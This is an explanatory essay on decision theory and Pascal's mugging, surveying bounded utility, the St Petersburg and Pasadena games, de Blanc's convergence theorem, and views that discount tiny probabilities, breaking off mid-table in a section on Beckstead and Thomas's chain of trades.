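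An agent that could be persuaded to believe any promise, however large, is open to the original mugging. Suppose some experience would raise its probability that the mugger is telling the truth to one half, and that this experience is R times more probable if he is. By Bayes' rule, the agent must already give his promise a probability of about 1/R. If the same R is enough for every promise, the mugger can skip the demonstration and promise much more than R times the value of the wallet. The agent can escape by requiring more evidence for larger promises, but then a lifetime of evidence wouldn't be enough for some of them. Unless opposite promises cancel the stake, an agent that multiplies probability by utility and has no limit to its utility must either pay some muggers on their word alone or refuse to believe others whatever they do.

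## The view that utility has a limit

An agent can multiply every utility by its probability and still refuse a mugger's offer if no outcome is good enough to make up for the odds. This requires its utility to have an upper limit. Decision theorists call such a utility function bounded, and they usually add a lower limit too, so that no tiny risk is bad enough to outweigh everything else.

Suppose acting costs 1 unit in every branch, and no outcome can bring the agent more than 1,000 units before subtracting that cost. If the act succeeds only in a branch with probability p, it is worth at most

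1,000p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above 1/1,000. A less likely branch can't justify the act, whatever the agent would find there. In general, the cut-off is the cost of acting divided by the largest possible gain.

The agent still counts branches below the cut-off. A branch with a probability of one in a million can add 0.001 units to the value of an act, which is enough to settle a choice between otherwise equal options. Several unlikely branches can also justify an act together if it succeeds in all of them and their probabilities add up to more than 1/1,000. But a mugger gains little by adding more promises, because together they can't be worth more than 1,000 units.

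One bounded function gives saving n lives a utility of

1,000n ÷ (n + 1,000).

Each further life saved adds utility, but less than the one before. Saving one life has a utility of 0.999, saving 1,000 lives has a utility of 500, and saving 999,000 lives has a utility of 999. The medicine with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is therefore worth 5 units, and the agent prefers it to saving one person for certain. Petra Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. Like the medicine, the charity saves ten lives in expectation, but the agent values it at less than 10⁻²³ units and saves the one person instead.

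An agent with bounded utility will still pay a mugger something, since a tiny chance of reaching the limit has some value. Kosonen (2022) adds in her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that the agent might lose all its money if the mugger kept repeating the offer.

### The St Petersburg game

The main argument for a limit is that expected utilities may otherwise be infinite or undefined. It starts from a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

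1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past any finite number. A player whose utility is proportional to money should therefore pay any finite price for one game, despite having a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli replied in 1738 that the utility of money rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling of a sum adds the same amount. If we count only the prize and ignore what the player already owns, the expected utility is

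log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2 log 2 = log 4,

and the game is worth $4. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that this repairs only the original game. As the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, larger prizes bring the problem back.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Original prize | Its logarithm | Larger prize | Its logarithm |
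|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.301 | $100 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.602 | $10,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.903 | $100 million | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 1.204 | $10 quadrillion | 16 |
| Expected value, all tosses | | Infinite | 0.602 | Infinite | Infinite |

The same method produces a game with infinite expected utility for any utility function that rises without limit, however slowly, because the nth toss can always be given a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. The prizes could be days in heaven instead of money, if each day is as good as the last.

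A limit on utility solves the problem. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested one in 1728, when he wrote that twenty million coins would give him no more pleasure than ten million. Suppose utility can't exceed 1,024 units, which is 2¹⁰. The first ten tosses each add 1 unit to the game's expected utility. The chance that the game goes beyond ten tosses is 1/1,024, and the prize is then worth 1,024 units, so all the later tosses together add 1 more unit, for a total of 11. Even with a limit of 2¹⁰⁰ units, the game is worth only 101 units.

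Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying, because no bank could pay the larger prizes. But an agent that thinks there is even a one-in-a-quintillion chance that the offer is genuine will still assign it infinite expected utility, since an infinite sum divided by a quintillion is infinite.

Infinite values also make sensible comparisons impossible. A game that pays 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game on every toss is plainly better, yet both have the same infinite expectation, and so does a coin toss for the right to play either. In the Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units if the first heads comes on an odd toss and loses 2ⁿ/n units if it comes on an even one. The expected utility is then

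1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which comes to about 0.69 in this order. Adding the same terms in another order gives half as much, and some order gives any total one likes. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

Unbounded utility also conflicts with continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, if the agent has preferences about gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of playing the St Petersburg game, and otherwise getting nothing, be worse than a guaranteed modest gain. Kosonen points out that any chance of playing, however small, has infinite expected utility, so no chance is small enough.

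A separate argument, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* attributes to the economist Robert Aumann, doesn't involve infinite sums. If utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, even one in a trillion, there would be a prize so good that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, dying if they lost. Anyone who would refuse all such offers has a bounded utility function, unless they give the long and happy life infinite utility.

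### De Blanc's theorem

An agent with unbounded utility might hope never to meet a St Petersburg game. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for one kind of agent, every untried option has the same defect. The agent puts a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. The theorem makes these assumptions:

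- The agent has tried a finite number of inputs. Its hypotheses about the environment include every computable function that fits the results so far, where a function is computable if some program can work it out.
- It gives each of these hypotheses a positive probability. The probabilities needn't be computable, but there must be a computable rule that takes a hypothesis's program and gives a positive number no greater than the hypothesis's probability.
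- Its utility depends on the number it gets back, and the size of that utility, whether positive or negative, is always at least as great as some computable function that has no limit.

The expected utility of any input that the agent hasn't tried is then undefined. So, for such an agent, a computable utility function gives well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof finds hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

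1. List all programs in order, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for the untried input. B grows so quickly that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that sets a record, construct a hypothesis that agrees with all the results so far, and whose answer to the untried input has a utility at least as large as the record, in one direction or the other.
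3. By the second assumption, the probabilities of these hypotheses can't fall faster than a computable rate. So for infinitely many of them, the utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability.
4. Each of those contributes at least 1, or at most −1, to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size never settles on a value.

This is a more general version of Yudkowsky's worry about the mugger, and it applies even if nobody makes the agent an offer. De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about its whole sequence of perceptions. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that considered fewer hypotheses, had a utility function that no program can approximate, or cared about something other than its perceptions, as people do who care about their families and not just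 about how their families appear to them. Such an agent's expected utilities might still be undefined for some other reason. A bounded utility function, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest solution, guarantees that they are defined.

### Keeping utility unbounded

Some people would rather change the axioms than limit utility. A forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Some curves have no well-defined area, but nobody concludes that numbers must have an upper limit. The post describes a revision of Savage's axioms that allows unbounded utility, gives the St Petersburg game an infinite value, and excludes games like Pasadena. One commenter objected that people who think they might be offered such a game do have preferences about it, which the revised theory doesn't cover. The author replied that preferences about everything can't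 all obey reasonable-looking axioms.

Jeffrey's theory already allows unbounded utility. Savage's theory covers so many acts that some of them are St Petersburg games if there are good enough prizes, whereas Jeffrey's axioms require every proposition the agent considers to have a finite desirability. This requirement keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't help an agent that thinks it might face a St Petersburg game.

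The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two games by taking the difference between their payoffs at each toss, weighting it by the probability that the game ends there, and adding up the results. A game that pays 1 unit more whichever toss ends it is then better by exactly 1. But the method fails if one game offers a free St Petersburg ticket as a bonus for ending on the second toss and the other offers it for ending on the third. The first game is clearly better, since its bonus is twice as likely, but the sum contains an infinite gain and an infinite loss, so it is undefined.

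Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead gives such gambles infinite values of different sizes. It uses the hyperreal numbers, in which an endless sequence of ordinary numbers represents a single number, which may be infinite. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Ord treats an infinite sum as the number that its running totals represent, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … is ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω.

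For the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible prizes of 1 unit, 2 units, 3 units and so on, and adds each one's contribution. Only the powers of two contribute anything, and each contributes 1, so the running totals are

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The nth of these is log₂ n rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω rounded down. This value is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth exactly half as much.

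Ord has to give up continuity, at least in its usual form, because on his view any ordinary chance of gaining ω units, however small, is better than playing the St Petersburg game for certain. He could keep continuity only by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

He also gives up a version of the sure-thing principle, under which a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible prizes. The St Petersburg game has infinite value but always pays a finite prize, so a player who gives up something of equal value to play is certain to regret it. Kosonen describes how an agent can lose money this way. Suppose it holds a ticket for a version of the game that pays 1 unit more on every toss. Once it learns its prize, it will pay $100 to exchange that prize for a new St Petersburg ticket. It foresees this and would rather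 keep the better ticket, so it pays $50 in advance to rule out the exchange, even though it could have kept the ticket for nothing.

The values also depend on the order of addition. Adding the contributions toss by toss would make the St Petersburg game worth ω. Whether 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive also depends on which version of the hyperreals one uses. An agent that satisfies de Blanc's assumptions, with unlimited good and bad possibilities, could face sums like that whenever it compares two acts.

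Ord objects to a limit mainly because it changes our values in ordinary finite cases to solve a technical problem about infinite ones. His method weakens the argument that unbounded utility leaves an agent unable to compare its options. He acknowledges that it does nothing to stop muggers, because a tiny chance of an infinite reward still outweighs any finite good. He suspects the solution is to limit what morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose the worse option.

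### What a limit costs

An agent close to its upper limit of utility will pass up vast gains to protect what it has, which is an example of timidity. With the function given earlier, saving 999,000 lives for certain has a utility of 999. A 99.9% chance of saving any larger number is worth less than 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, so the agent refuses a 0.1% risk to those lives, even to save everyone else who will ever live.

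Small harms can also outweigh enormous benefits. In a case Kosonen takes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, an agent chooses between two options whose results depend on a coin toss. The first saves a trillion happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second saves far more lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. Saving a trillion lives brings the agent's utility to less than a millionth of a unit below its limit. If each headache lowers utility by a millionth of a unit, the agent chooses the first option, however many more lives the second would save.

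If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, the agent's choices also depend on things it can't affect. Suppose the limit is 1,000, and there is an 80% chance that humanity's past was so good that the world already has a utility of 999, and a 20% chance that it was mediocre and the utility is close to zero. One option adds any number of happy lives if the past was good, and the other adds ten happy lives if it was mediocre. The first adds less than 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of expected utility, and the second adds about 0.2 × 9.9 = 1.98. The agent therefore prefers a 20% chance of adding ten happy lives to an 80% chance of adding any number of them.

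A higher limit makes such cases more remote, but it also weakens the protection against muggers. If the utility of Bostrom's Pascal can't exceed the value of a trillion happy days, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the mugger's reward is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day. His wallet is worth one happy day, so he keeps it. If his utility is proportional to happy days up to a limit of 10²⁰, he hands over the wallet for the chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, as before.

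Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one limit over the other. A defender can answer that utilities describe preferences, so nobody has to pick a number. Pascal can find his limit by asking what chance of the best possible outcome he would accept in exchange for a happy day. That works if he already has settled preferences about such chances, but he may have turned to decision theory because he doesn't have them.

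### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen's own objection concerns people who accept a limit but also think that the value of an outcome depends on the total well-being in it. There could be any number of people, so the total has no limit. To get a bounded utility, they have to convert the total with a function that flattens out, such as

1,000W ÷ (W + 1,000),

where W is total well-being.

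In one of Kosonen's cases, Alice faces a choice that affects nobody else. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome. The safe option gives Alice a well-being of 100 either way, while the risky one gives her 200 on heads and 50 on tails. Many other people will have very good lives on heads, with a total well-being of 9,000, and neutral lives on tails, with a total of 0.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
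|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's well-being, risky option | 200 | 50 | 125 |
| Alice's well-being, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone else's well-being, either option | 9,000 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Utility of the total, risky option | 901.96 | 47.62 | 474.79 |
| Utility of the total, safe option | 900.99 | 90.91 | 495.95 |

The risky option is better for Alice. It gives her more well-being on average, and it is still better if we apply the same flattening function to her well-being alone (107.14, against 90.91 for the safe option). The two options are equally good for everyone else, but the bounded theory ranks the safe one higher.

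If Alice were the only person, the option she prefers would also be the better one under the theory. The presence of other people changes this result because their good lives on heads bring the total close to the limit, so her extra 100 units of well-being add less than 1 unit of utility, while her loss of 50 on tails still subtracts about 43.

Changing the utility function doesn't help. Consider a bet that is equally likely to raise or lower Alice's well-being by some fixed amount. Kosonen proves that if utility has an upper limit, the theory implies rejecting the bet when the rest of the world is happy enough, and if utility has a lower limit, the theory implies accepting it when the rest of the world is miserable enough. Other people's happiness doesn't change whether the bet is good or bad for Alice, so in either case the theory gives the opposite verdict in some possible world.

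The result is awkward for utilitarians, who often defend their view with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person's good and the overall good both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and whatever is better for some people and worse for none is better overall, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the weights are equal and the number of people has no limit, neither does the sum. A utilitarian who wants utility to have a limit must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

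People who don't add up well-being can avoid the problem. If value depends on average well-being, and each person's utility has a limit, the average has a limit too and needs no conversion. But average views have other implausible consequences. Kosonen also shows that ignoring small probabilities, the main alternative to a limit, can likewise favour options that are better for no one and worse for some.

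## The view that tiny probabilities count for less or nothing

A limit on utility makes a mugger's promise less valuable. An agent can also refuse him by giving the promise no weight, however valuable it would be. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this for the St Petersburg game, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In the simplest version of small-probability discounting, also called Nicolausian discounting, the agent chooses a threshold t and ignores every outcome with a probability below it. It then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, so an option is worth

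Σ P(o) × U(o) ÷ Σ P(o),

where both sums cover only the outcomes o with a probability of at least t.

Kosonen lists three thresholds that defenders have proposed. The last column gives the value of the St Petersburg game under each threshold if utility is proportional to money.

| Author | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon (1777) | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has this chance of dying within a day, and reasonable people ignore it | About $13 |
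| Condorcet (1785) | 1 in 144,768 | A 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day exceeds a 37-year-old's by this much, and nobody loses sleep over the difference | About $17 |
| Monton (2019) | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Nobody need take seriously the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row | About $50 |

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds but ought to ignore chances below their own. Nicholas Smith holds only that they may ignore them. He wanted to find a definite value for the Pasadena game. He allows that the threshold might vary between situations and might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

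Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* also argues that we may ignore tiny risks, but it starts from everyday choices. A cook who is missing an ingredient decides whether to drive to the shops without considering the risk of killing someone on the way. Smith argues that an ideal reasoner, with no need to save effort, might ignore that risk too. Many people wouldn't kill an innocent person to prevent any number of mild headaches, yet would drive to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache. If every headache counts equally, an expected-utility maximiser can have the first preference only by giving the death an infinitely negative utility. Any risk of a fatal accident, however small, then outweighs the friend's headache. An agent that ignores the tiny risk of an accident can have both preferences.

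The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, a fifth of Monton's threshold, so he would keep his wallet if he used that threshold. With Buffon's higher threshold, he would also ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. But no threshold removes every fanatical choice. An agent with Monton's threshold and unbounded utility would still give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something good enough. Kosonen points out that this seems no better than giving it up for a slightly smaller chance.

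### A lottery in which every prize is unlikely

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, each with a different prize, from $1 to $1,000,000. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 holds one ticket. The ticket is worth about $500,000, but each prize has a probability of 1 in a million, so the agent ignores all of them and its formula divides zero by zero.

A detailed enough description makes any outcome improbable, even that of an ordinary coin toss. Kosonen suggests treating outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. This removes irrelevant details but doesn't help with the million prizes, which all differ in value. The agent could lower its threshold until some outcomes count, but this fails for an idealised dart that has zero probability of hitting any given point on a board.

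Ignoring outcomes can also lead an agent to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. In the simplest case, the agent is indifferent between getting nothing and getting a free ticket with a negligible chance of $1,000,000. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves this case, but not every case. In Kosonen's next example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 3%.

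| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays more than A if the number is 50 and the same otherwise. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both, since its probability is 1% in A and 2% in B. A is then worth 50/99 × $10 = $5.05 and B 49/98 × $10 = $5, so the agent chooses A.

One repair is to ignore unlikely branches instead of unlikely outcomes. The agent groups together all the numbers that make no difference to any payoff, and drops each group whose probability is below the threshold. Here it drops 50 and 51, finds A and B equally good on the remaining numbers, and chooses B as a tie-breaker. But the grouping depends on which options it compares. Suppose the threshold is 2% and there are three options:

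| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Sure thing | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Compromise | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares the gamble with the sure thing, 1 and 2 form a single branch with a probability of 2%, which is high enough to count. The gamble is worth $20, so the agent prefers it. The agent prefers the sure thing to the compromise because it ignores the 1% chance of drawing 1. But when it compares the compromise with the gamble, 1 and 2 are separate branches and it ignores both, so it prefers the compromise and its preferences form a cycle.

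Comparing all three options at once avoids the circle. The agent then ignores 1 and 2 and takes the sure thing. But if the compromise were unavailable, it would take the gamble, so removing an option it didn't choose changes its choice.

### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids these problems. The agent lists an option's possible results from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and averages what is left. In the lottery with a million prizes and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it removes the 100 smallest prizes and the 100 largest. The other 999,800 still count, although each is as improbable as those it removed. Raising the top prize from a million dollars to a quadrillion wouldn't change the ticket's value.

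For options A and B, the agent removes 3% from each end and values both at about $5.11. It then breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility and chooses B.

Kosonen considers tail discounting one of the most plausible versions of the view. Another, which she calls stochastic discounting, keeps the probability of the best results but treats them as no better than the highest level the agent has a non-negligible chance of reaching. It likewise treats the worst results as no worse than the lowest level the agent has a non-negligible chance of falling to.

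### Cibinel's dilemma

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) gives examples of both.

Suppose an agent uses tail discounting and judges each option by how good the world as a whole would be. It can give money either to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives or to research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research's success lies in the upper tail, so the agent ignores that possibility and chooses the charity.

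If there is also a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the agent does, the chance of a world at least that good is no longer negligible, and part of that probability falls outside the tail. The extra 10⁻¹⁸ probability from the research then counts in full and adds a billion lives in expectation. The agent therefore funds the research, although its donation is no more likely to achieve anything than before.

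To avoid this, the agent can judge each option by the difference it would make to what would happen otherwise, and cut off the tails of those differences. Barrett calls this difference-making discounting. The 1% chance drops out of the comparison, and the agent chooses the charity again. But its preferences now depend on its starting point. Suppose it ignores any change with a probability of 5% or less, and can have one of three prospects:

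| Probability | 90% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | $1,000,050 | $1,000,050 | $50 |
| Hot | $1,000,100 | $100 | $100 |

If the agent starts with Cold, swapping it for Medium gains $50 but carries a 5% chance of losing nearly $1 million. The agent ignores that chance and swaps. With Medium as the new starting point, it swaps for Hot for the same reason. Swapping Hot for Cold costs $100 but carries a 10% chance of gaining nearly $1 million. The agent doesn't ignore a 10% chance, so it swaps back. If it pays a dollar for each swap, it ends up with Cold again and $3 less.

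Cibinel argues that letting the discounting threshold vary with the context doesn't help, because the agent will still make fanatical or cyclic choices. Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework to support discounting, we must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether a normative theory of decision is possible.

### Mixed gambles

Kosonen's main objection to both tail and stochastic discounting is that they violate independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Mixing a gamble with something else makes its results less probable and can push them below the threshold. The agent then values the gamble differently inside a mixture than on its own.

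An agent that ignores probabilities below 1.5% would refuse a coin toss that wins $1 on heads and loses $1,000,000 on tails. But if it has a 98% chance of receiving $1 outright and a 2% chance of being offered the toss, it prefers a plan to accept the toss. That plan gives it a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, while a plan to refuse gives it a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. The agent ignores the 1% chance of loss, however large the loss, but still counts the 2% chance of nothing.

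This preference can cost it money. Suppose that when one of those 2% of cases arises, it can still withdraw before the toss. It foresees that it would withdraw, which it now regards as the worse plan, so it pays a small sum to give up that option. It could have had the same gamble for free by not withdrawing.

An agent could avoid paying by sticking to the plan that looked best at the start. But it would then have to go through with an even chance of losing $1,000,000 for the sake of $1. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view permits that.

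Barrett describes a similar conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle. There are two boxes, and the agent again ignores chances of 5% or less.

| | Winners (5%) | Winners (5%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Before learning whether the boxes are winners, the agent ignores the million, so it values the risky box at about $20 and the safe one at $109. If it learns that they are winners, the million has a probability of one half, and the risky box is far better. If they are losers, the risky box is better by $10. Because the risky box is better either way, Savage's businessman would take it without waiting for the news, whereas this agent would pay to take the safe one before the news arrives.

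### Risks that add up

People who think tiny probabilities should count often point to everyday precautions, such as the seat belts and bike helmets that *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, discusses. Suppose that leaving a seat belt off raises a driver's chance of dying by 1 in 10 million on each trip, and that fastening it is a slight nuisance. A driver who applies Buffon's threshold to each trip ignores the risk every time, even though it adds up to about 1 in 250 over 40,000 trips.

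Nicholas Smith and Monton answer a related objection from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs by saying people should judge relevantly similar choices together. The driver should compare a policy of wearing a seat belt with a policy of not wearing one, and a risk of 1 in 250 is well above the threshold. This gives the right answer, but it needs a rule for which choices belong together. If Bostrom's Pascal expects to meet six independent muggers in his life and judges their offers together, the chance that at least one is honest is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is above Monton's threshold. He would then have to take their promises into account again.

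Evaluating a long series of choices together may even favour ordinary expected value. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a whole series in which they always chose the option with the highest expected value, and that this preference should guide each choice in the series. The argument is strongest for risks like the driver's, which recur often enough to average out, and weaker for a chance so small that it will probably never occur in any series a person could face.

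Small risks also add up across people. If someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, each person enjoys a moment's excitement and has only a negligible chance of being hit. Ignoring that chance makes the shot better for each person, even though the bullet will very probably hit somebody. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must reject the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for each person.

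Her other example is an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid hits the Earth, although the systems together would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then each operator's decision would depend on how many other systems exist. An operator with the only system in the world would do nothing, despite having the same chance of success as each operator in the group.

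Regulators face the same issue when they disregard a hazard that gives each person less than a one-in-a-million chance of death. In a population of 300 million, such a hazard could still kill nearly 300 people. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a rule for ignoring small risks will either wrongly recommend ignoring some things, such as somebody's certain death, or be unusable by people with ordinary abilities and information. *Why De Minimis?* (2007) argues that only policymakers' limited ability to reason could justify such cut-offs, and that it's unclear which cut-offs this would justify.

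Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that an agent that ignores a branch becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. The agent will also refuse any bet on that branch. Using ignored branches to break ties helps only when the options are otherwise equal.

### Far-fetched possibilities

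Some philosophers therefore look for a test that doesn't depend on an outcome's probability alone. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers with the same expected value. A shifty stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for some pocket change. For the same price, a warlord promises to release medicine that will save millions of children, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Kaczmarek would refuse the stranger but pay the warlord. Both payoffs are extremely unlikely, but only the stranger's would overturn our understanding of the world.

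Kaczmarek first considers letting an agent ignore any possibility that would force a large enough revision to its picture of the world if it came true. This goes wrong when the agent is unsure which picture is right. Suppose an agent builds a device that would destroy the world under one theory of quantum gravity and do nothing under another, and finds the theories equally plausible. Destruction would require a large revision under the second theory. The average revision across the two theories might still be large enough for the agent to ignore that outcome, even though switching on the device would be madness.

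In Kaczmarek's final version, a possibility is outlandish only if the agent has very little combined belief in all the pictures of the world under which it could happen. The magic is outlandish by this definition, but the device isn't. The agent may ignore outlandish possibilities but doesn't have to. This view explains the two reactions well, but it brings back a threshold, now for how little the agent must believe those pictures of the world. It also seems to offer no protection against Balfour's mugger, whose argument about future generations uses only ordinary facts about the Earth.

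Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, uses abnormality instead of low probability. An agent may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough for the act to lead to it. Any given ticket in a fair lottery could quite normally win, so the agent needn't ignore all million prizes. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith's test would also let people ignore the snow in Los Angeles.

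Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that risks add up and that Smith's measure of risk doesn't reflect this. The objection is serious if each trip without a seat belt is unlikely to end abnormally but a lifetime of them is dangerous. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting the idea of a maximal risk partly avoids the criticism.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

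Barrett calls a theory "moderate" if it rejects fanaticism. He argues that fanaticism is so implausible that only very strong arguments could justify it, and that the usual objections to discounting small probabilities either can be answered or apply to fanatics too. He doesn't claim that discounting is free of problems.

A common objection is that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Condorcet's was 1 in 144,768, and it is hard to believe that a chance of 1 in 144,769 deserves completely different treatment. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't. Some probabilities are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, with no exact line between them. He gives the same reply to arguments that reach fanaticism through a long series of small steps. Vagueness explains why each step looks harmless, but it leaves open what an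 agent should do when a probability falls in the vague region and the stakes are enormous.

Barrett accepts that agents who ignore small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades. But an expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility can too, as in the earlier case where it pays to exchange its winnings for a new St Petersburg ticket. It would pay any finite sum for the exchange, which Barrett considers worse than the discounter's losses. This comparison favours discounters only over fanatics, because an agent with bounded utility can avoid both kinds of loss. Barrett rejects bounded utility because of its verdicts in cases like the earlier one about humanity's past.

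He leans towards difference-making discounting, despite the circle from Cold to Hot and back. He thinks that an agent should judge its options by the difference they make, and that what happens in distant galaxies or happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect that judgement. But an agent that discounts this way sometimes prefers one option to another even though the preferred option has no better chance of reaching any level of value, and a worse chance of reaching some.

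### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory reduces the weight of unlikely gains gradually, without a threshold. An outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the option's other possible outcomes. The theory is meant to accommodate risk aversion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

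To value an option, list its possible utilities from the lowest, u₁, to the highest. The agent is certain of getting at least u₁. Each improvement on that counts according to the probability of getting at least that much, after a risk function r has adjusted the probability:

u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse, and a best outcome with a probability of 1/1,000 gets a weight of one in a million. The medicine with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is then worth 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 lives, so the agent chooses to save one person for certain instead.

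The same agent gives more weight to unlikely disasters. A worst outcome with a probability of 1/1,000 has a weight of 1 − 0.999² = 0.001999, nearly twice its probability. The homeowner from earlier refused a seal that would save her 1,500 units in a flood and cost her 2 otherwise. If a flood is the worst outcome whether or not she fits the seal, and she squares probabilities in this way, it is worth

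(0.001999 × 1,500) − (0.998001 × 2) = 1.0025,

so she fits it.

Like small-probability discounting, Buchak's theory gives up independence, so it can allow the common choices in Allais's problem. For example, an agent with r(p) = p¹·³ and utility proportional to money takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble in the second.

But the theory doesn't rule out fanaticism. With r(p) = p², the original St Petersburg game is worth only $3 if utility is proportional to money. If the prizes are instead $4, $16, $64 and so on, each further toss adds $3, and the game's value is infinite again. Bostrom's mugger can also raise his offer. His promise of 10¹⁸ happy days now has a weight of 10⁻³², so it is worth almost nothing, but a promise of 10³⁴ days is worth 100. If utility is unlimited, r can prevent this only by falling to zero at some probability above zero, and the agent would then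 be back to ignoring small chances of gain, as in Kosonen's stochastic discounting.

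## Where the views on tiny probabilities part

Weighting every outcome by its full probability, limiting utility and ignoring small chances all face striking counterexamples, so examples alone won't settle which view is right. Philosophers have therefore looked for principles that all sides find hard to reject, and worked out which ones each view must give up.

### Chains of small trade-offs

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by another 0.1%.

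| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

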